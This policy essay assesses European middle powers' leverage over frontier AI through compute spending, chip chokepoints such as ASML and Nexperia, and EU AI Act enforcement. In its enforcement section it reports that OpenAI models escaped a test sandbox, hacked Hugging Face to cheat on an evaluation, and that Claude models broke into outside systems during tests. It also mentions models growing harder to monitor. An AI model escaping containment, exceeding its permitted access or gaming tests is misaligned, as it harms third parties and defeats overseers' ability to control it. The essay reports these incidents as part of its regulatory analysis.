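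Leicht's budget of $500 billion over four years averages $125 billion a year. Fortune reported in October 2026 that Amazon planned about $220 billion of capital spending for the year, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion. Together, that is up to $740 billion, and at that rate the four companies would spend Leicht's entire budget in about eight months. Brookings concludes from similar figures that no coalition of middle powers could match this spending.

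A European or allied project would not need to match everything these companies build, since much of it serves cloud customers, advertising and social media. The world's five best-equipped AI developers probably had access to less than half of all AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*. Leicht's estimate is based on the planned compute of one large American developer and assumes that a project with few customers at first would need less compute for running models.

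One year of Leicht's project would cost $125 billion, about twice all the public and private money committed to production under the EU's first Chips Act. The Act's €525 million for design start-ups would fund the project for less than two days. The alliance could still afford it, since the EU, Britain, Canada, Australia, Japan and South Korea together produce around $35 trillion a year, and $125 billion is less than 0.4% of that. Leicht expects them not to try, because finance ministries would have to stake so much on a project with no clear customers. Leicht also guesses that every six months of delay would add at least $100 billion to the price.

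A rough calculation suggests that one large leading-edge fab could process enough wafers for three million Blackwell processors in four years. Each processor contains two pieces of silicon of about 800 square millimetres, and around 60 pieces of that size fit on a wafer. If half of them work, a wafer yields 15 processors. Three million processors would then take 200,000 wafers, or about 4,200 a month, while a large leading-edge fab can process 20,000 or more a month.

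One plant could therefore supply the whole project and still be mostly idle. Since most of a fab's costs are the same whether it is busy or not, its owner would have to find other customers for the remaining capacity, and those customers could go to TSMC instead. A fab might cost $20 billion to $30 billion, far less than the $275 billion or more that Leicht allows for compute. The alliance would have more trouble getting a competitive manufacturing process, and enough orders to keep improving it, than paying for the plant. It would also need memory, packaging and a chip design worth making.

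### How long would it take?

TSMC announced its first plant in Arizona in May 2020 and was producing 4-nanometre chips there in late 2024. This took four and a half years even though TSMC already knew the process, had customers waiting and could send experienced engineers from Taiwan. By the time the plant was running, TSMC was preparing to make 2-nanometre chips in Taiwan. The EU would start with no operator, no process and no agreed budget, so its date of 2030–2033 for pilot production is not especially cautious, and volume production would come later.

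AI models change much faster than chip plants can be built. METR, which evaluates AI models, estimates the length of the tasks they can complete half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would take. For its mostly software tasks, this was about an hour in March 2025. In November 2026 METR reported up to 27 hours for public models, with the figure doubling about every 3.6 months. That improvement took 20 months, less than half the time TSMC needed in Arizona. Nobody knows how long the trend will last, but a plant that opens in 2033 will have no effect on testing or release rules that governments and developers settle this decade.

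Data centres are quicker to build than fabs, but they still take years, and delays are expensive. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) finds that how soon a site can get electricity matters more than energy prices or taxes. It estimates that a one-year delay would cost a 100-megawatt American data centre more than $500 million over its life. Leicht's project would need 5 to 6 gigawatts, so the same delay would proportionally cost it over $25 billion, although a project with little to sell at first would lose time more than revenue.

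### When entry might get easier

The case for a European chip improves if AI progress slows. A factory that opens in 2033 would then still be useful, and its owners would have time to improve it. Accelerators also age quickly, so data centre owners will have to replace them every few years, and a latecomer would get more than one chance to sell to them. But slower growth would also leave a leading-edge European plant with fewer customers, and the German Marshall Fund warns that future models may need fewer chips.

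Chips for running finished models may be a better opening than chips for training. A designer that knows which models a chip will run can leave out unneeded features and write far fewer software routines. It could also undercut Nvidia, which spends only about a quarter of its revenue on making its products. Contrary Research's *Token Costs Threaten Frontier Lab Dominance* reports that OpenAI and the American chip designer Broadcom took nine months to design such a chip, Jalapeño, and send it for manufacture, with some of the work done by OpenAI's own models. If AI makes chip design this much faster, small European teams could benefit too. However, OpenAI had Broadcom's experience and could count on running its own models on the chip at enormous scale.

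A new kind of hardware could upset Nvidia's position more thoroughly. In *The Future's Not Set*, a reply to Leicht, guywj thinks there is a good chance that AI will split into specialised models and hardware, in which case spending everything on copying today's frontier would be a costly mistake. Europe has strong research in photonics, which uses light to carry data, and one of the EU's pilot lines is for photonic chips. But, as Leicht argues, the companies that already have the most compute and researchers are also the most likely to find a better approach to AI. They could also buy a promising European start-up, as SoftBank bought Graphcore.

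Even the favourable cases mostly make chips easier to design, and Europe would still depend on foreign manufacturing. A European company with an excellent new inference chip in 2028 would have to compete with Nvidia for Taiwanese packaging and South Korean memory as a much smaller customer.

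## Did control of ASML give the Netherlands influence over Washington?

In November 2022, Washington wanted the Netherlands to stop selling some of ASML's lithography machines to China. Over the next two years the Dutch government gave Washington most of what it wanted, though more slowly than Washington would have liked. Every leading-edge chipmaker needs ASML and no rival can replace it, an advantage most chip programmes lack. If any position in the supply chain gives a middle power influence, ASML's should. Bradford, Li and Waxman (2025) write that its machines give Europe "great leverage". The Dutch trade minister, Liesje Schreinemacher, took a similar view in November 2022, saying that the United States could not simply impose its wishes "because the Americans need us too".

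### The talks over immersion machines

The talks concerned ASML's immersion machines, an older type that uses deep ultraviolet light and holds a film of water between the lens and the wafer to print finer patterns. Chipmakers can use them to make chips from 40 down to 7 nanometres, good enough for AI accelerators some years behind the best. Nikon is ASML's only competitor in immersion machines. The Netherlands had already stopped exports to China of extreme ultraviolet machines, ASML's most advanced, in 2019, after Prime Minister Mark Rutte visited the White House, according to *Why ASML's Semiconductor Monopoly Doesn't Give Europe Strategic Control* (Casteels, 2026).

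In October 2022 the US government restricted exports of 11 types of American chipmaking equipment to China. American companies lost sales that foreign competitors were still free to make. Many commenters on the rule objected that Washington had acted alone. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs American export controls, replied in *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023) that the security concerns were too urgent to wait for an international agreement.

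President Biden raised immersion machines with Rutte in January 2023, and the two governments reached an unpublished deal that month. CSIS's *Clues to the U.S.-Dutch-Japanese Semiconductor Export Controls Deal* noted that some of the Dutch changes might never be published, because officials could start refusing licences they used to consider case by case.

The published controls depended on a machine's overlay, which is how far each new layer it prints on a chip is out of line with the one below. Immersion machines can make the finest patterns only by printing the same layer in several passes, so a machine with poor overlay would produce too many faulty chips.

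| Date | Government | Change |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | United States | Restricts 11 types of American equipment |
| June 2023 | Netherlands | Requires licences for immersion machines with an overlay of 1.5 nanometres or less |
| October 2023 | United States | Requires American licences for machines between 1.5 and 2.4 nanometres, if they are going to advanced Chinese fabs |
| January 2024 | Netherlands | Revokes part of a licence it had granted ASML |
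| September 2024 | Netherlands | Requires Dutch licences for machines between 1.5 and 2.4 nanometres |
| December 2024 | United States | Extends the foreign direct product rule to more chipmaking equipment |

The first Dutch threshold covered ASML's NXT:2000i and newer immersion models, but not the slightly older NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i. Washington imposed its own threshold in October, which covered those two models as well. Van Gerven (2023) observed in *New US export restrictions sideline Dutch government* that this restricted ASML further than the Dutch government was prepared to go. The Dutch government regained control of the licences for both models in September 2024 by adopting Washington's threshold, at which point the American licence requirement lapsed.

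### How American law reaches a Dutch machine

Washington has two ways to claim authority over a machine that a Dutch company builds in the Netherlands.

Washington can restrict ASML's sales to China based on the American parts in its machines. Foreign goods bound for China normally fall under US export rules if controlled American parts make up more than 25% of their value. A €60 million ASML machine containing €6 million of these parts would be at 10% and need no American licence. In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security cut the threshold to zero for the older immersion machines, so a single controlled American part was enough to bring one under US rules.

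Under the foreign direct product rule, the United States can control goods made with American technology or software, even if they have no American parts. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) extends the rule to equipment containing chips that nobody could have made without American technology. A lithography machine contains many chips, and engineers design nearly all chips with American software, so ASML's machines would still be covered if the company replaced every American part.

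The rule applies only to certain combinations of goods, buyers and destinations. In December 2024 Washington exempted equipment shipped from the Netherlands and Japan, which by then had their own export controls, but the rule covered ASML machines that owners re-exported from other countries.

American officials can't stop shipments from leaving ASML's factory in Veldhoven, but they can punish the company elsewhere. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* lists fines, asset seizures and a ban on buying American technology as possible penalties. The ban would be the most serious, because ASML gets its extreme ultraviolet light sources from California.

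### What former officials remember

Dylan, in *Challenges to Chokepoints*, tested whether ASML had helped the Dutch in these talks. Dylan, who used to lead policy work at the UK's AI Security Institute, interviewed former senior American and Dutch officials who had taken part. The interviews support the view that, without American pressure, the Netherlands would not have restricted immersion machines when it did. It had good commercial reasons not to restrict them, since China accounted for 70% of ASML's immersion sales in 2024.

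There is some evidence that the Dutch had influence. The American controls of October 2022 hurt American companies first. Alan Estevez, the official in charge of export controls, told allies that this showed the United States had "skin in the game". The controls also addressed a Dutch complaint that American etching and deposition machines were helping Chinese chipmakers do without extreme ultraviolet lithography.

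The Dutch also gained time. Five months passed between the January 2023 deal and the Dutch controls, and in September the government gave ASML licences to keep shipping restricted models until January 2024. ASML reportedly sent 21 deep ultraviolet machines to China in October and 16 in November. China's share of ASML's sales rose from 14% in 2022 to 29% in 2023. Even the American rule of October 2023 was useful to the Dutch, because they could tell Beijing that Washington had forced them.

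Dylan's explanation for most of this gives the Dutch less credit. Washington would not have restricted its own companies unless it expected to slow Chinese chipmaking. The two governments had agreed the timetable in advance, so the wait was not a Dutch victory. When the Americans noticed how many machines were going to China, they complained to ASML and the Dutch government, which partly revoked the licence. ASML said in its *Statement regarding partial revocation export license* (2024) that the revocation affected a small number of Chinese customers and would not materially change its 2023 results. Most of the machines had already gone, so the delay was worth a lot to ASML, whether or not the government had bargained for it.

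Dylan also asked why Washington had not used the foreign direct product rule from the start. One former official called the rule a "pistol on the table". Most cited Biden's commitment to alliances, and some had worried that foreign companies would redesign their products to avoid American parts. No former US official mentioned fear of Dutch retaliation, and several wished they had pushed harder.

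The Dutch also had a little influence because companies such as ASML might, over many years, redesign their products to avoid American parts. This influence came from the companies' possible choices rather than from anything the Dutch government might do at once. The Bureau of Industry and Security was concerned enough to adjust its licensing policy in 2023 so that foreign companies would have less reason to drop American parts.

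The study has several weaknesses. It is a preview of a longer paper and doesn't give the number of interviews. Former officials may also prefer to remember that they weren't intimidated. The Dutch never threatened to withhold machines from American or allied chipmakers, so the interviews show that an unspoken threat had little effect, but they don't show what an open threat would have done.

The talks were also about sales to China, which Washington considered a matter of national security, and not about how American companies test or release AI models. Washington might have granted a modest request on that subject, such as sharing test results with European regulators, more readily than an exception for Chinese chipmakers. But the Dutch government was using whatever goodwill it had to protect ASML's sales, and it would probably have had to give up some of those sales to win any concessions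 on safety.

### The MATCH Act

The Biden administration was patient with allies in general, so it is hard to tell whether it gave the Dutch more time because of ASML. The Netherlands now faces a harsher test of its influence over Washington.

In April 2026, two Republican and two Democratic U.S. senators introduced the *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026). The bill would give allies that make chipmaking equipment 150 days to match American controls on China, with one possible extension of up to 90 days. If a country didn't comply and diplomacy had failed, the Commerce Department would have to restrict its equipment directly. The bill covers machines with any American content, and it presumes that the chips inside a machine depend on American technology. It would also stop companies from servicing equipment in the Chinese fabs it covers.

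The Dutch government first tried cooperation, without success. In June it joined Pax Silica, an American-led group that coordinates chip and AI supply chains, hoping to convince Congress that further restrictions were unnecessary, according to *Trade minister Sjoerdsma to fly to US to lobby against Match Act* (Darroch, 2026). In July the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, told ASML that one of its extreme ultraviolet machines might have reached China, which ASML denied. In November support for the bill grew during a controversy over Nvidia and suspected chip smuggling.

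The Dutch then became more outspoken. The foreign ministry called such measures "unacceptable between partners" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*). The trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament that if the bill passed, the Netherlands would ask the US administration not to enforce it (Stan, 2026, *Dutch minister says US chip curbs bill puts Europe at a disadvantage*). Parliament wrote to Congress, and the prime minister, Rob Jetten, looked for European support.

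In all of this, the government relied on persuasion and, at least in public, did not threaten to withhold anything. It has reason to be careful. JP Morgan has cut its forecast of ASML's 2028 revenue by 10% because it expects the bill to reduce Chinese orders, and a trade fight with Washington could cost far more.

The outcome was still open in early December. Sponsors hoped to attach the bill to the annual defence bill, but the Democratic senator Ruben Gallego called it too broad and said it might be postponed until 2027, according to IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026). A narrower bill would be some evidence of Dutch influence, but Gallego also expected Congress to keep tightening controls on China, so the Dutch may once again gain only a delay.

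### Three conditions for leverage

Dylan concludes that a middle power must meet three conditions to get real leverage from a chokepoint:

1. It controls something that leading powers cannot easily replace.
2. Losing it would cost the leading power more than it would cost the middle power.
3. The middle power can withstand retaliation, in the same supply chain or elsewhere, for long enough to matter.

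ASML meets the first condition for extreme ultraviolet machines, although Chinese engineers are working on an alternative. The Economist's *Has China obtained the world's most important machine?* cites a Reuters report that a team including former ASML employees completed a prototype in early 2025. The United States has no project of comparable scale under way.

The second condition is harder to meet, because a halt in Dutch exports would take effect slowly. ASML makes about 70 extreme ultraviolet machines a year, and chipmakers could keep using those they have. The halt would also first hurt TSMC and Samsung, whose governments the Netherlands would want as allies. Withdrawing the ASML engineers who maintain the machines would work faster but hurt the same companies. ASML's own losses would start immediately. Less than 1% of its revenue of more than €32 billion came from Europe in 2025.

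ASML fails the third condition most clearly. The United States could stop the supply of light sources and design software, then put pressure on the Dutch through trade, finance or defence. One of Dylan's interviewees doubted that the Dutch would win such a contest.

South Korea's high-bandwidth memory is easier to replace in principle, since the American company Micron makes it too. But Micron would have to increase its output more than fivefold to supply everyone. South Korea therefore meets the first condition for at least a few years.

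Memory also meets the second condition better than lithography does. Nvidia's production would fall as soon as its stocks of memory ran out, perhaps within months, and American cloud companies would notice quickly. South Korea would also suffer badly, because chips made up about a quarter of its exports in 2025. It is hard to say which side would lose more.

South Korea fails the third condition for much the same reasons as the Netherlands. Its memory makers use American equipment and software, and American troops help defend the country against North Korea. Washington has already shown that it can restrict exports of Korean memory. In December 2024 it added high-bandwidth memory to the goods that need a licence for export to China, and the foreign direct product rule extends this requirement to memory from South Korean factories.

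### Nexperia

In 2025 the Netherlands got into a dispute with China over another chip company, Nexperia. This time the other side had the leverage.

Nexperia is a Dutch company that makes simple, cheap chips, mostly for cars, and is owned by Wingtech, a Chinese group under American sanctions. In late September 2025 the United States extended these sanctions to companies Wingtech controls. The next day the Dutch government used a 1952 emergency law to give itself a veto over Nexperia's decisions, because it feared the chief executive was moving technology and production to China. A Dutch court then suspended him. Court documents showed that American officials had told the Dutch in June that Nexperia would probably need a new chief executive to be exempt from the sanctions.

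The Dutch had legal control of Nexperia, but the company packaged about 70% of its chips in China. Within days the Chinese government banned the export of those chips. Other companies make similar chips, but carmakers need months to test and approve a replacement. Honda had to cut production in North America, and European manufacturers warned of stoppages.

After Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in South Korea on 30 October, the United States suspended the wider sanctions for a year and China began to allow exports again. In November the Dutch government suspended its order.

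China met all three conditions, at least for a few weeks. Carmakers could not replace the chips in time, the lost sales meant little to the Chinese economy, and the Netherlands had no strong way to retaliate. The episode shows that even a very simple product can provide leverage if the state that withholds it is much stronger than its opponent. Washington and Beijing settled much of the matter between themselves, although the company was Dutch.

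### Could middle powers pool their chokepoints?

guywj accepts that ASML alone gave the Dutch almost no leverage, and even thinks it attracted more American pressure. But nobody has seriously tried to combine several chokepoints. The essay takes up a list by Judith Dada, who wrote in The Economist after the United States restricted Anthropic's models in June 2026. It includes Dutch lithography, South Korean memory, Japanese chipmaking equipment, Canadian and Norwegian energy, German industrial data and British expertise in security. A coalition would use these to bargain for access to frontier models. guywj argues that trying this first would cost far less than Leicht's $500 billion project, and that the same coalition could build its own model later if bargaining failed.

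Pooling would help most with the first of the three conditions. Micron can make memory without South Korea, but not easily without Japanese materials and Dutch machines, so a joint threat would close off the main substitute. Pooling would also help with the third condition, because Washington would have to spread its retaliation over several countries, and they could compensate one another.

A Dutch embargo would add less to a joint embargo than the number of chokepoints suggests. If South Korea withheld its memory chips, Nvidia's output would collapse, and a Dutch embargo would make little further difference for years, though the Netherlands would still face the full consequences of taking part.

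This gives each member a reason to leave. Washington could offer the Dutch an exemption from the MATCH Act, or South Korea lower tariffs, and whoever accepted first would get the best terms. guywj concedes that the United States might draw allies away one by one. EU law would make this easier because, as Casteels points out, each member state decides its own export controls. The Commission could not stop The Hague from making a separate deal.

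Middle powers could also respond to chokepoints by building alternatives. ORF Middle East proposes that Japan, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and India develop a rival to ASML's machines, using Japanese materials, Korean factories, Emirati money and Indian engineers. This would be a very long project, given how long extreme ultraviolet lithography took to develop the first time. If it succeeded, it would weaken the strongest chokepoint a European coalition could offer.

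Most of these plans are about access to technology, but the safety organisations Conjecture and ControlAI have proposed using collective pressure to stop other countries from developing superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at almost everything. Leicht, who opposes their plan, describes it in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong* as a coalition that would go as far as threatening to sabotage critical digital infrastructure in the United States. Leicht also calls their paper "admirably honest" about how much pressure it would take to change a great power's behaviour.

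Leicht objects that such a coalition would not hold together. Its members have different governments and interests, each would gain a great deal by defecting, and the plan has no "off-ramps", or points at which they could safely back down. European governments are already selective about which disputes they enter because they fear American retaliation. Voters might not forgive them for risking their economies for a benefit that the whole world would share. Leicht also expects open talk of coercion to damage safety advocates in the United States, where opponents already accuse them of importing European rules.

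The objection about shared benefits is weaker if a government believes that superintelligence could kill its own citizens, because preventing it would then be in the national interest even if other countries benefited too. But each government would still prefer the others to take the risk, and the coalition would need several of them to reach that conclusion at about the same time.

Leicht's own $500 billion plan also relies on a threat, but one meant to secure a supply of chips. That threat is more believable than one meant to win a safety rule. A government that has just lost its supply of chips has less left to lose by retaliating, and it can promise to stop as soon as the supply resumes. To win a safety rule, it would have to start the conflict while trade was still normal and keep it up until Washington or an American company changed its policy. Chokepoints are therefore more likely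 to protect a middle power's access to AI than to give it a say in how others develop the technology. Leicht allows, however, that governments that felt sufficiently threatened by advanced AI might use their position in the chip supply chain to halt its development, even though this would be "economically suicidal".

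## How far does EU law reach developers who build elsewhere?

Market access is a more ordinary kind of leverage than a chokepoint, and the EU has already used it on frontier developers. In autumn 2026, officials in Brussels questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about how they contain their models during tests. Both companies are American and the EU has little AI compute of its own, but the officials could question them because the AI Act applies to any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever it is headquartered (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026).

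The Act mostly requires developers to test, document and report, which costs them little. More expensive rules would be less likely to spread beyond Europe. The Act also may not cover what a developer does with a model before selling it.

### Five conditions for the Brussels effect

Anu Bradford, the Columbia University law professor who coined the term "Brussels effect" in 2012, set out five conditions under which EU rules spread abroad in this way. The EU needs a large market, the capacity to enforce its rules, and rules stricter than those elsewhere. The companies or customers it regulates must be unable to avoid the rules by moving, and making a separate version for Europe must be impractical or too expensive.

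Apple's products show why the last condition matters. The EU required phones to have a common charging port from the end of 2024, and Apple switched its new iPhones to that port worldwide in 2023, since making two kinds of phone would have cost more. When another EU law required Apple to allow rival app stores, Apple at first allowed them only in the EU. Software can check where a user is, so a separate European version was cheap.

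Frontier AI meets the first three conditions fairly well. The EU has 450 million consumers and long experience of regulating foreign technology companies, but it has few specialists in frontier models. When the Act's rules for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, no American law imposed similar duties, but California passed such a law the following month.

The Act applies to models offered in the EU wherever they are trained, so moving a training run from Ireland to Texas wouldn't exempt a developer. A developer can still avoid the Act by keeping its model out of the EU. In 2024 Meta withheld models that handle images as well as text from the EU, citing unpredictable regulation, and Apple delayed several AI features there. Privacy and competition law caused most of these decisions, so they show that withholding products from the EU is practical, but not that safety rules would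 lead developers to do it.

OpenAI's dispute with Italy's data protection authority shows how quickly a company can leave a market and return. In March 2023 the authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI blocked Italian users. It came back about four weeks later with clearer privacy notices and age checks. A few days before returning, it let users everywhere turn off their chat history. This may have been a small Brussels effect, although OpenAI said it had been working on the feature for months.

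EU rules about how developers build and test models are more likely to have effects outside Europe than rules about what the finished product may do, because a developer can more easily change the product for Europe alone. Training is expensive, so no developer would want to train a second frontier model for Europe. Protecting only the European copies of the weights would be pointless, because a thief needs just one copy. The results of tests for dangerous capabilities apply to the model in every market. But a developer can easily add filters or switch off features for European users alone, or release a model later in Europe. It can also write a safety report and show it only to European officials.

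### What the law requires of the most capable models

All providers of general-purpose models must document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Providers have further duties for models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, the Act's threshold for systemic risk. About 10,000 Nvidia H100s running at 40% of peak speed would reach that threshold in a month. Every leading developer trained a model above it some time ago.

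A provider must tell the Commission within two weeks of knowing that a model will cross the threshold. It must also reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, protect the model and the machines that hold it from attack, and test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* lists the main systemic risks as cyberattacks, harmful manipulation of people, models escaping human control, violations of fundamental rights, and disasters involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

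The Act doesn't explain how to do any of this, but the safety and security chapter of the Code of Practice does, for companies that sign it. The developer first writes a framework setting out which risks it will look for and how much risk it will accept. It evaluates each new model against those criteria, adds safeguards where needed, and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. It must normally send the AI Office a Model Report explaining the decision by the time it releases the model in the EU. Outside evaluators must also test the model, unless it is similar to one already shown to be safe or the developer can't find qualified evaluators.

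The chapter also sets deadlines for reporting incidents. A developer has two days if its model is involved in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm to people, property or the environment.

These rules are mostly procedural. Each developer chooses its own limit for acceptable risk, and the AI Office can challenge that limit but hasn't set one for the whole industry, so two companies could follow the same chapter carefully and reach opposite decisions about similar models.

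The Commission's first list of signatories to the Code, published in August 2025, included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and France's Mistral. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, saying that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. No major Chinese developer was on the list. Companies that don't sign have the same basic duties under the Act, but they have to show the AI Office another way of meeting them.

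On 2 August 2026 the Commission gained the power to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, require a provider to reduce risks, and restrict a model, withdraw it from the market or recall it. An implementing regulation on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, requires the Commission to specify the technical means a provider must use to give access, and lets it appoint independent experts to evaluate models. Fines can reach 3% of a provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor (2026), a law firm's bulletin. Stan notes that a provider can be fined just for refusing a request for information.

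### Would a developer comply, pay or leave?

Suppose an American developer, Meridian, has $50 billion in annual revenue, a fifth of it from the EU. To comply, it employs 200 people at $300,000 each and spends $40 million on outside testing and security, for a total of $100 million. The maximum fine is 3% of $50 billion, or $1.5 billion. Meridian would lose $10 billion in revenue if it left the EU. If it keeps 40 cents of each of those dollars after the cost of serving EU customers, it would lose $4 billion in profit.

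Compliance is the cheapest choice, at 0.2% of revenue. Ignoring the rules would make financial sense only if Meridian thought the chance of the maximum fine in a given year was below one in 15. Even if Meridian expected that fine every year, paying $1.5 billion would cost it less than the $4 billion it would lose by leaving the EU market. A recall is a stronger threat than a fine because it would cost Meridian the full $4 billion. But it would also take away a tool that many European businesses rely on, so the Commission has reason to keep it for extreme cases.

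The result changes if a rule makes the product worse. A safeguard might make the model refuse more requests and cut profit by 1% wherever Meridian uses it. At the same margin, Meridian earns $16 billion a year in profit outside the EU, so using the safeguard there would cost it $160 million a year. If a separate European version costs $300 million a year to maintain, Meridian will use the safeguard everywhere. If the safeguard cuts profit by 5% instead, the cost outside the EU rises to $800 million a year, and Meridian will make the separate version.

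The Brussels effect is therefore strongest for rules that are cheap to follow. Testing and documentation cost little compared with a frontier developer's revenue, while a rule that delayed every model by six months could cost far more than setting a separate European release date. The example leaves out reputation and competition, which could strengthen or weaken the effect. It also assumes steady profits, and a fast-growing company that is losing money might care more about its release dates than this year's European income.

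### The first enforcement

The AI Office talked with developers for a year before it could fine them. The European Commission says it still prefers to use these "technical compliance dialogues" first, although it now has stronger tools. Two incidents just before the new powers took effect made it harder to justify starting with cooperation alone.

In July 2026 OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had escaped from a secure test environment. Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026) reports that the models exploited an unknown flaw in another company's software to reach the internet, then broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, to cheat on the test. At the end of the month, Anthropic said that its Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations during cybersecurity tests. An official said in a report carried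 by Euronext that both companies told the Commission before they told the public.

The Commission sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents providers, gives that date in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. On 26 August, Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* quoted the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, as saying that the powers had come into use that week. Some reports give later dates because the Commission discussed the requests again in September and sent new ones in October. The Commission's public statements do not give the day of the first round, but they make clear that the questions about the July incidents were separate from that round.

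More than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received the August requests, as Borak reported in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (2026). The Commission didn't name them. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) adds that the Commission left out some developers it was already in close contact with. The questions covered security, outside evaluation, copyright and how companies monitor the use of their models. Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) reports that one question was whether models run in environments they can't break out of.

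The Commission's tone hardened in September, when its spokesman Thomas Regnier said it was "high time" for providers to get their house in order and that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall" models in extreme cases. According to Cornelißen's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026), it is new for the Commission to mention a recall publicly in connection with particular incidents.

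OpenAI and Anthropic had already handed over documents voluntarily. The AI Office judged the documents insufficient, according to Constantin. By 9 October the Commission had formally asked both companies for more, dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported. On the same day, the Commission held a special meeting of its Scientific Panel, a group of 60 independent experts, who then contributed their own questions. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* says the companies had to describe every case in which a model breached containment, state whether the EU was affected, and explain what they had since changed in their risk assessment, safety and security. By late November the Commission was also asking about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor, Uuk notes in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026).

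By early December nobody had paid a fine or lost access to the EU market. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson said only that it was assessing the companies' replies, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*.

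Four months without a penalty is normal for the Commission. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* compares the AI Act with the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. The Commission opened a case against X within months of that law applying to the largest platforms, but none of its early cases led to a fine in the first year. It fined X €120 million in December 2025, two years after opening the case. Lawfare argues that the early cases still mattered, because platforms took their duties more seriously once they saw the Commission use its powers. But frontier developers release new models every few months, so an AI Act decision in 2028 would concern models that hardly anyone still used.

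The AI Office is also small. In June 2026, 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe, and Stan counted 36 people in the unit responsible for evaluating models. Even if all 40 did nothing else, there would be little more than one person for each company that received the August requests. The Scientific Panel and outside contractors add expertise, but the panel's members have other jobs. In an open letter summarised by Uuk, three civil society groups, supported by researchers including Stuart Russell, point out that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. They ask the EU to build the capacity to check such claims, for example about compute use and test results.

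Enforcement is likely to be harder against developers with little business in Europe. The Act requires foreign providers to appoint a representative in the EU, but the Commission would struggle to collect a large fine from a Chinese company with no European offices or customers. If the company has published its model's weights, a recall can't remove the copies people have already downloaded.

### Does the law cover a test?

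The inquiry into OpenAI and Anthropic may depend on the Act's research exemption. The Act doesn't apply to research, testing or development of a model before a company places it on the market or puts it into service. Both incidents happened during tests, and lawyers quoted in October argued that this put them outside the Commission's authority.

People familiar with the Commission's preparations told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure of risk assessment. The argument would be that the Act regulates how providers handle systemic risk as well as the finished model. A company that sells models in the EU must assess and reduce their risks, and according to a recital, which helps courts interpret the Act, this should continue throughout a model's life. If the company's test environments fail to contain its models, its risk assessment was arguably wrong.

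The exemption ends when a model reaches the market, so it offers less protection if the company was already selling the model that escaped. Stan described Sol, one of the two OpenAI models, as the company's flagship. Cornelißen reports that the Commission wouldn't say which versions of the models were available in the EU.

The exemption has an exception for "testing in real-world conditions". The agents' attack on Hugging Face's servers probably does not qualify, even though it happened outside the laboratory, because the Act defines such testing as a deliberate trial of a system for its intended purpose and nobody intended the attack. The Commission would probably do better to rely on the provider's continuing duties instead.

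A narrow reading would leave a large gap. Developers test and use their most capable models internally before releasing them, and some of the worst accidents could happen in that period. If the exemption covers all of it, the EU can regulate a model's sale but not the months of work that led to it. But under a broad reading, companies might stop sharing the results of risky tests, or avoid running them, if every failure could bring a fine. The EU's courts will probably have to decide, and none had done so by December.

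More European compute would help with this problem only if developers did such testing in Europe. Even then, the exemption would apply, although national authorities could investigate the break-ins under ordinary criminal law.

### Did the EU change what developers do?

The AI Act's requirements look a lot like what leading developers were already doing. Anthropic published its first safety framework in September 2023, OpenAI in December 2023 and Google DeepMind in May 2024. All three came before the Code, whose drafters borrowed from them. Knowing that European rules were coming may have encouraged the companies a little, but they also had commitments to the British and American governments and their own reasons to test for dangerous capabilities.

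California's frontier AI law, SB 53, makes the EU's contribution harder to isolate. It took effect in January 2026, and its main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

| | AI Act and Code of Practice | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Over 10^25 FLOP | Over 10^26 FLOP |
| Safety framework | Goes to the AI Office | Public, with some redactions |
| Deadline for incident reports | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
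| Use inside the company | Disputed before release | Regular summaries of risk assessments go to the state |
| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation |
| Power to withdraw a model | Yes | No |

SB 53 requires more openness and explicitly covers internal use, while EU law carries much larger penalties. A developer that publishes a framework in 2026 could therefore be responding to either law, or to neither.

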